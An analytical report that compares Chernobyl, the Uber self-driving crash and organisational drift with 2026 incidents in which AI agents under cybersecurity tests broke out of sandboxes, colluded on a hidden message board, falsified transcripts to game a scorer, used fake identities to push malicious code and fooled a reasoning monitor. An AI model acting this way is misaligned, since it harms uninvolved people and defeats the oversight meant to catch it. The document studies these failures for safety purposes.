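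In a 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, argued that INSAG-7 was still wrong. He rejected the idea that a high flow of cooling water had made the reactor unstable by letting boiling begin at the bottom of the core. He had an interest in defending the plant's staff. The dispute doesn't affect the finding about the rods.

### The warnings before Chernobyl

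In 1983, three years before the Chernobyl accident, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the design, and his organisation said it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. They did neither. Many people apparently believed that the conditions that would make the flaw dangerous would never occur, but according to INSAG, almost all of those conditions occurred on the night of the accident.

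An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had exposed weaknesses in the RBMK design, but the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused it. The Soviet authorities had approved the design even though it didn't meet the country's own safety requirements. INSAG thought an independent safety review would surely have found the faults.

Byrnes's claim still holds, but it applies at least as much to designers and regulators as to the people in the control room. The Chernobyl operators broke some rules, but INSAG first blamed them for several things they had permission to do. The chief design engineer knew about a dangerous flaw and left it in place, which is a clear case of a known precaution going unused.

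The accident was also a failure of method, because the control rods that Byrnes mentions were faulty. If the operators had followed every written rule, they would probably have avoided the explosion that night. But the reactor would have remained dangerous. INSAG thought that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have set off an almost identical accident.

INSAG was told that engineers made several changes to the remaining RBMK reactors after 1986. They weakened the effect of steam, sped up the emergency shutdown and added a numerical display of the rod figure to the control room. Bypassing the emergency protection now took two keys. People had already considered some of these changes necessary before the accident.

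INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its first report on Chernobyl. The term means the shared habits that determine how an organisation responds to warnings, anomalies and schedule pressure. In 1992 INSAG found safety culture lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers and regulators as well as operators.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving car division, the Advanced Technologies Group, and was driving itself around a test route with one employee in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published a detailed record of the last few seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental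 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
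| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, registers an emergency and holds back from braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the employee takes over | Starts to steer left |

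The Uber car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit a woman crossing the road. Its software had detected her in plenty of time but couldn't predict her path. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also treated anything classified as "other" as stationary. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk.

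Uber knew that people jaywalk. It used motorised dummies to train its test drivers to watch for this, and the drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

### The braking that Uber had disabled

Uber had limited the car's emergency braking in two ways. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the danger or the employee took over. It didn't alert the employee when this delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its settings allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

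The Volvo also came with factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's setup switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's command if both sent one.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian braking. Still, the result suggests that the emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, might well have saved her.

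Uber later changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system would have priority. When it resumed testing in December 2018, both systems could run at the same time, and Uber had removed the one-second delay. It could have made these changes before the crash, though they would have taken engineering time.

### The employee, the company and the state

Both kinds of braking were restricted, so the car depended on its human monitor. Uber required her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to report unusual events on a tablet. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself.

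The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She told investigators she had been looking at the tablet just before the crash, but its records showed she wasn't using it then. After the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the spot and could see, from 637 feet away, a colleague standing in for the victim. At 45 miles per hour, the car would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover that distance. The officer knew where to look, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

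The NTSB described the Uber safety driver's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. This complacency resembles the approval fatigue among the testers in Anthropic's study.

Uber had made such lapses more likely. Until autumn 2017 each test car carried two employees, but Uber removed the second so it could put more cars on the road. It banned phone use and pointed a camera at the driver, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so they had good reason to expect that others were breaking it too.

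Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager, no formal safety plan, and nobody whose only job was to assess the risk of its road tests. Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without first reviewing their safety plans, and still did when the NTSB finished its report. The federal government invited companies to submit their own safety assessments but did not require them to.

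The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the victim's decision to cross where she did, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

Noncompliance is easier to see in the Uber crash than at Chernobyl, because the employee broke a clear rule. But Uber could have expected somebody to break it, and had removed most of the safeguards that would have protected the public when that happened.

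### Why looking at the model is not enough

Someone who examined only Uber's software would find that it kept changing its classification of the woman. Fixing that fault would have helped. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, it classified her as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

But the faulty program doesn't explain why Uber was testing it on a public road at night with a single, poorly supervised driver. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) argues that AI safety researchers often miss this kind of cause. The paper compares real cases with a well-known 2016 list of safety problems by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which classifies accidents by where the technical design process went wrong.

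Raji and Dobbe point out that Uber was testing an unfinished product, so everyone should have expected it to fail. Uber had equipment for supervising its drivers but seldom used it. The crash therefore differs from absent supervision, a known technical problem in which nobody is in a position to correct the system, though it looks similar at first. They find a similar pattern in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The driver could have overridden the car's Autopilot, but he relied on it too much and wasn't ready to act. They conclude that the main problem in both crashes was how people used a safety feature, rather than whether it worked.

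They exaggerate the NTSB's support for this view by reporting that it named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the official cause. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and treated safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. Still, their emphasis on safety culture may be more useful for prevention. Replacing the distracted driver would have made little difference if her replacement had worked alone, with the same long stretches of nothing to do and the same lack of supervision.

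Their conclusion also goes too far if it means that technical faults seldom matter. The software fault and the weak supervision were both necessary for the crash in Tempe, so better software might have saved the woman even with the same driver and managers.

### Normal accident theory

Uber's engineers had a legitimate reason not to run both braking systems at once, because the systems could have interfered with each other. This kind of problem is central to normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow set out in 1984. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies the theory to AI.

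Perrow argued that some systems will sooner or later have accidents that their operators can't understand as they happen. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built.

An added safety device can make this worse, because it is one more part that can fail or interact with the others. A system with ten parts has 45 pairs that might affect each other, and an eleventh part adds ten more. Most of these pairs will never cause trouble, and the device may still prevent far more accidents than it causes. But its designers need to check how it affects the rest of the system, as well as whether it works on its own.

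During the Three Mile Island accident, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the people relying on them. Williams and Yampolskiy see the same risk in tools that explain what an AI system is doing. If such a tool gives a wrong explanation, the operator may take longer to find the fault than if the tool had only reported that something was wrong.

Perrow also thought that organisations face a dilemma between central control, which helps everyone act together but couples the parts of a system more tightly, and local control, which lets operators react quickly but makes the system more complex.

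Supporters of high reliability theory reply that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. They credit practices such as constant training, and a shared commitment to safety that lets people on the spot make decisions that still serve common goals.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories. An organisation may start with good habits, then slowly depart from its written procedures as people look for quicker ways to work. This may cause no trouble until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely, which they can no longer do. An accident may be inevitable given enough time, but that matters little if the system will be out of use before then.

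Neither Chernobyl nor the Uber crash was inevitable in Perrow's sense. The Chernobyl operators couldn't have known on their own what the control rods would do, but the designers could have told them. Uber knew that people jaywalk, and it later found a way to run the two braking systems together.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the *Challenger* disaster to understand how an organisation can drift into danger while its staff believe they are acting responsibly. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

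Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies face the same danger. They identify four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure** makes people who want to delay prove that something is unsafe, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
- **False assurance from prior success** leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
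- **Structural secrecy** keeps warnings from reaching people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide up their work.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens when a regulator comes to trust the company it is supposed to check.

Barkett and colleagues illustrate these mechanisms with three industrial accidents. Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in freezing weather but were overruled. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling small faults with improvised fixes that they didn't report. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

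Barkett and colleagues conclude from these cases that organisations can complete their safety processes "in full compliance" and still cause a catastrophe. *Challenger* supports this well, because the engineers' objections and the managers' decision to overrule them both went through the proper channels. The 737 MAX gives it some support, since Boeing assessed each change to the flight-control program and judged it acceptable. Three Mile Island is a poor example, because operators who improvise fixes and don't report them aren't fully complying, even if everyone around them does the same. Chernobyl would have been a better example, because the operators had official permission to disconnect the emergency cooling.

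The claim also depends on which standard an organisation follows. A company's own procedures are a lower standard than the best practice of its field. In the *Challenger* case, the booster engineers were competent in their field and thought the launch was unsafe, so procedures can permit something the relevant experts oppose. Byrnes could accept this and still say that people failed to follow best practice.

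### How well the three cases transfer to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues chose these accidents partly because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how organisations drift, but not how often drift ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies in industries such as rail, healthcare and nuclear power, which found similar behaviour in all of them. This makes it more likely that AI companies behave this way too, but it doesn't show how many will have a serious accident.

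The lesson that past success doesn't guarantee safety also applies to AI. If each launch of a spacecraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster, there is still about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that twenty launches in a row will go safely. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but for most of the previous five months its cars had carried one employee instead of two, so the trips with two employees were a poor guide to the risk with one. Similarly, an AI developer that replaces its model every few months may have a lot of data on the old model, but the new one can fail in different ways.

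Production pressure is plausible too, given how closely AI companies compete. Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted inside these companies, but they rely mainly on writing about the incentives in an AI race, including the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They don't have records of launch decisions like those investigators obtained after *Challenger*.

Barkett and colleagues' evidence of structural secrecy includes safety researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that the companies put products first. They acknowledge that researchers might also leave organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. The control rod flaw seen at Ignalina is a much clearer example of a warning that changed nothing, but investigators could establish this only after the Chernobyl accident.

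The comparison with Boeing needs the most adjustment. The FAA was an established regulator that had come to rely too heavily on the company it regulated. Barkett and colleagues call the erosion of oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI, but they also describe AI governance as embryonic, and oversight that barely exists can't erode much. Arizona in 2018 is a closer parallel because it had no safety review for Uber to weaken. A government in that position has to create an independent check first and then protect its independence.

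AI also lacks the settled standards that the older industries had. Shuttle engineers could inspect a seal after a flight and measure the damage, but AI developers often can't tell whether odd behaviour is a warning or just how the model works. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger, because developers can't correct faults they don't recognise. The lack of standards also makes their theory harder to test, because it's hard to show that a company has departed from a norm the industry hasn't agreed on.

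AI companies have an advantage over NASA and Boeing at a comparable stage, because many of their staff have read about these accidents and the leading companies employ substantial safety teams. Barkett and colleagues accept this but doubt that awareness is enough while the same managers control both safety and release dates. The Uber crash gives some support to that doubt, because Uber knew its drivers used their phones and still rarely checked on them.

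Barkett and colleagues suggest testing whether AI companies are learning or drifting by comparing successive versions of each company's published safety policy with the events that preceded each change. If a company is learning, its policy should change in response to new safety findings, whereas if its standards are drifting, the policy should loosen after rivals make progress. They haven't yet carried out this study, and a change that followed both a safety incident and a rival's launch would be hard to classify.

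## The 2026 cases of AI agents leaving their test environments

Investigators of reactor and aircraft accidents usually have detailed records, but outsiders have rarely had them for AI companies. That began to change in the summer of 2026, when several developers and a government institute published accounts of AI agents that had attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. These tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems. The usual format is capture the flag, in which the agent gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network.

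A test environment, or sandbox, should keep the agent away from real systems during testing. In tests built by the security company Irregular, nobody had set up the isolation properly. At OpenAI, agents got past existing controls. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), staff had given the agents internet access on purpose.

### Isolation that nobody had set up

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests models for AI developers. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. The attack on Hugging Face was a separate case, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

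After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic looked for cases of its own in the records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers the Google and Meta cases.

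| Model | When | What it did to real systems | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Between April and July | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Between April and July | Published malicious software that ran on 15 computers, then entered a security company's database | 30 July |
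| Internal research model (Anthropic) | Between April and July | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 30 July |
| Gemini (Google) | May | Broke into three companies | 18 September |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | July | Broke into a website and altered its database | 5 August |

Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The mistake weakened two safeguards by opening a route to real systems and giving the models a false reason to treat whatever they found there as part of the exercise.

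The victims had no connection with the tests. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The January intrusion stayed hidden until August. Google disclosed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them.

Anthropic lists several precautions, none of them new, that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Someone could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs as the tests ran, or reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. Clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have helped too.

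Spot checks of the records would have been the weakest safeguard. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first search contained an intrusion, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one. Checking whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault before any model started work.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference in London that the cause was human error and time pressure. Bloomberg reports that he said a misunderstanding had left the isolation controls misconfigured for these tests, and that the models hadn't subverted any safeguards. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said his company had made it the same day.

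Lahav's account fits Anthropic's, but a one-day fix is little evidence of how well Irregular had the danger under control. Connections were open in Anthropic's tests from January, and Irregular's spokesperson traced Meta's case in July to the same problem. It took about six months for anybody to notice the fault, though the repair was quick after that. Lahav also runs a company that sells tests, so he has an interest in calling this a simple mistake. He has released few technical details, and an 11,000-word blog post he published in August didn't explain what had gone wrong.

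The adoption rule doesn't explain this failure well, because the people involved thought they already had isolation; they hadn't weighed its burden and decided against it. Reducing that burden wouldn't have helped them, but a safe default might have. If a test machine had no connection until someone deliberately opened one, a misunderstanding would more likely have led to a test that didn't run properly than to an attack on a third party.

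Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Meta has since promised independent checks that its test environments are isolated. Meta also said its scenarios would no longer mention real companies. This matters because Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

### Controls that OpenAI's agents got past

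OpenAI had isolated its agents in a sandbox that it had tested, but they escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and took credentials for other systems. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. By 19 July they had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

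An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In the test, ExploitGym, agents have to exploit software flaws to obtain a flag.

At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company examining the agents' conduct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% took part.

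The agents found a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by the Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026). Their written reasoning shows that they expected the program to check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack couldn't have raised their scores.

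Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and joined it anyway. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to harm a real system, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to. A few agents refused to take part, and some took steps to stop the transfer of private data.

About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though only in small trials. The false entries were meant to deceive the scoring program, and there was no sign that they were meant to deceive people. But investigators depend on the same transcripts, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification.

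METR acknowledges several limits on its inquiry. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, which left out the company's safeguards and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report. METR also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about the draft, but it stands by its conclusions.

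### The warnings OpenAI missed

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI first saw suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and linked it to the intrusion the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired and rebuilt it, but the people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

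These signs, like the warning from Ignalina about the RBMK's control rods, led to too little change. They are also better evidence of structural secrecy in an AI company than the departing researchers' complaints that Barkett and colleagues relied on.

OpenAI also had monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It was already running them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may overstate how well its July monitors would have done, because the company has since studied the incident closely. In a later experiment, the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product made the model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

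OpenAI's August account makes the company look worse than its first disclosure did. The sandbox it used was insufficient, and it had not switched on known monitors, which would have required no research breakthrough. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack and now requires the monitors for tests in which models of this ability or above use software tools.

### Internet access left open on purpose

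In July, AISI, a British government body, ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do. Unlike in the OpenAI case, no agent broke out of the sandbox, but between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten runs took 19 actions beyond the test against real people and organisations.

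| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. But the nine Mythos 5 runs that did so weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. One agent also took most of the 19 actions, as part of a single line of activity.

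In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

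AISI already limited which sites agents could reach in all its other evaluations, but not in this one. Nobody was using a dedicated tool to monitor the runs, so the alert came afterwards from general security monitoring. The instructions didn't forbid the agents from deceiving outsiders because AISI hadn't thought trained models needed that instruction.

AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The earlier tests were a poor guide to the new risk, as were Uber's trips with two employees in the car. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

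According to Bloomberg, Lahav and AISI both argue that giving some models controlled access to realistic online environments may be the best way to measure their hacking ability. A sealed test might understate what a model can do, and a developer could then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. AISI hopes that finer network controls will keep most of the realism, but it hasn't yet published evidence that they do.

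### Tasks the agents could not finish

In all three settings, many of the agents that attacked outsiders had got stuck. Anthropic's research model looked for other targets when it couldn't reach the fictional one. Opus 4.7 had similar trouble, and the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked after trying and failing to abandon its task.

The pattern is clearest at OpenAI. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, there were 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit wasn't exploitable. At AISI, faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

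Unsolvable tasks don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some of AISI's runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to finish properly. Still, test designers can easily confirm that a task has a solution and give the agent a way to report that it can't find one. AISI is adding such checks, and OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task looks broken.

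### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had been misled about where they were. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the models, the internal research model, stopped when it recognised a real system, whereas the oldest, Opus 4.7, had carried on.

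By September Anthropic had largely withdrawn this reading. It had restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the text. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote more about possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single results from the incident without the history, were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The company described the model's faults as biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

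The encouraging comparison between models also weakened. The research model didn't stop in most replays, so Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped in the original run by luck. Opus 4.7, which had looked worst in July, attacked significantly less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation.

These experiments also exposed a weakness in monitoring. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. OpenAI's confidence in monitors that read reasoning therefore depends partly on its models continuing to describe their situation honestly.

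### The October replays

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI each published a study of the AISI incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) used replays of the original transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

The timing of a warning made a large difference. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 13% of replays when researchers had added a warning to its notes beforehand, compared with 83% otherwise. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when it received explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic calls this momentum, because the model seemed to treat its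 own progress notes as evidence that its plan was sound.

AISI found warnings even less effective. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI researchers repeatedly edited a summary of the model's work to state that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and the rate of attack didn't fall. This seems to contradict Anthropic's early-warning result. The results may differ because AISI's summary described work the model had already done, so the warning arrived after momentum had built up. If so, a safeguard that only tells an agent it is doing harm will often come too late, and something outside the model has to be able to block the agent's actions.

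AISI's researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly whether attacking would hurt real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it had answered yes. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

In September, Anthropic built a simulated version of the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30%. Anthropic noted that in every case the models acted this way only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. This makes the newer models' lower scores hard to interpret, because a model that attacks a simulation might leave a real system alone,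 while one that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being evaluated. There is some evidence for the training explanation, as Anthropic found that adding more exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. But it never found the root cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, and its pre-release checks had given no warning of a problem this serious.

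### Misconfiguration or misconduct

Lahav blames configuration, and Bloomberg reports that some cybersecurity experts think correctly configured controls might have prevented some of the breaches. This is hard to dispute for the Irregular tests. Anthropic changed its mind about the models but still believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the isolation had been in place. Tighter network limits would probably have stopped most of what happened at AISI too.

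The attack depended on the model's conduct as well as on the open connection. Before Mythos 5 could publish its malicious software, it spent a long time trying to obtain a phone number and an email address, at one point looking for money to pay for them. Anthropic thinks a human taking the same test would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise. The best evidence that conduct matters comes from AISI's original runs, which were not simulated. Five models had the same kind of internet access as Mythos 5 and took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. Some of them may just have been less capable, so their restraint may not last as models improve.

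Better-behaved models are less dangerous, but they still need to be isolated during tests. Suppose the ratio from the October replays held in practice, and a model was 13/83 as likely as Mythos 5 to go out of bounds. Its rate at AISI would have been about 3% instead of 21%. Over 43 independent runs, it would still have had about a 76% chance of going out of bounds at least once. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. With 20,000 agents, an attack rate of one in a thousand would mean about 20 attacks if the isolation failed.

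Isolation has the opposite weakness, because whether it holds depends on how hard the agents inside try to get out. At OpenAI the misconduct came first, when agents that wouldn't give up on impossible tasks looked for ways out, shared what they found, and broke controls that might have held against a model that stopped when it got stuck. More persistent models therefore make isolation more likely to fail and harm more likely once it has. So a developer can't assume that two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will fail together only once in 10,000 tests.

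The two organisations that examined Mythos 5 most closely want both secure test environments and well-behaved models. AISI (2026) says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. It also studies how models behave, because people increasingly give them long tasks without supervision. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure one of several necessary layers of protection and wants Claude to behave properly when the other layers fail.

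Isolation can't protect strangers from agents that need the internet to do their work. On 18 July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page, it submitted a form falsely claiming that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Associated Press reports that the submission was marked as spam and never reached the police.

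## How organisations and laws get precautions followed

OpenAI had monitors that could have caught its agents before they attacked Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on those tests. Whether a company uses the precautions it has depends partly on how it treats warnings and deadlines, and partly on what regulators, courts and other outsiders can make it do.

### High-reliability organisations

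In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from disasters in other industries and from research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous systems for years without a major accident. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of model performance.) Like Raji and Dobbe, they consider the people and incentives around a model as well as the model itself.

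High-reliability organisations treat small anomalies and near misses as evidence about the state of the whole system. By contrast, when Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, it changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

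High-reliability organisations also value maintenance, because the people who look after old equipment often notice trouble first. In other organisations, managers who are behind schedule tend to cut maintenance to catch up. The US Navy shortened an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner. The submarine later sank, although the cause is still disputed.

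Staff also need the authority to stop work. Kroll and colleagues distinguish permission to raise a concern from an advance agreement that the concern will settle the matter. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch were only permitted to raise their concerns, so their managers could argue the point again and overrule them.

Companies that run large websites use a practical version of such an agreement, called an error budget. If managers promise that a service will work 99.9% of the time, it can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the engineers responsible for reliability can hold back new features. Senior managers can often overrule them, but the company deliberately makes this difficult and expects a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think the system works because leaders have committed in advance to a long-term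 interest in reliability. Where a company has no such interest, they expect that the pressure will have to come from outside.

Appointing an official critic is less dependable. In experiments, people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when their colleagues could tell the dissent was a formality.

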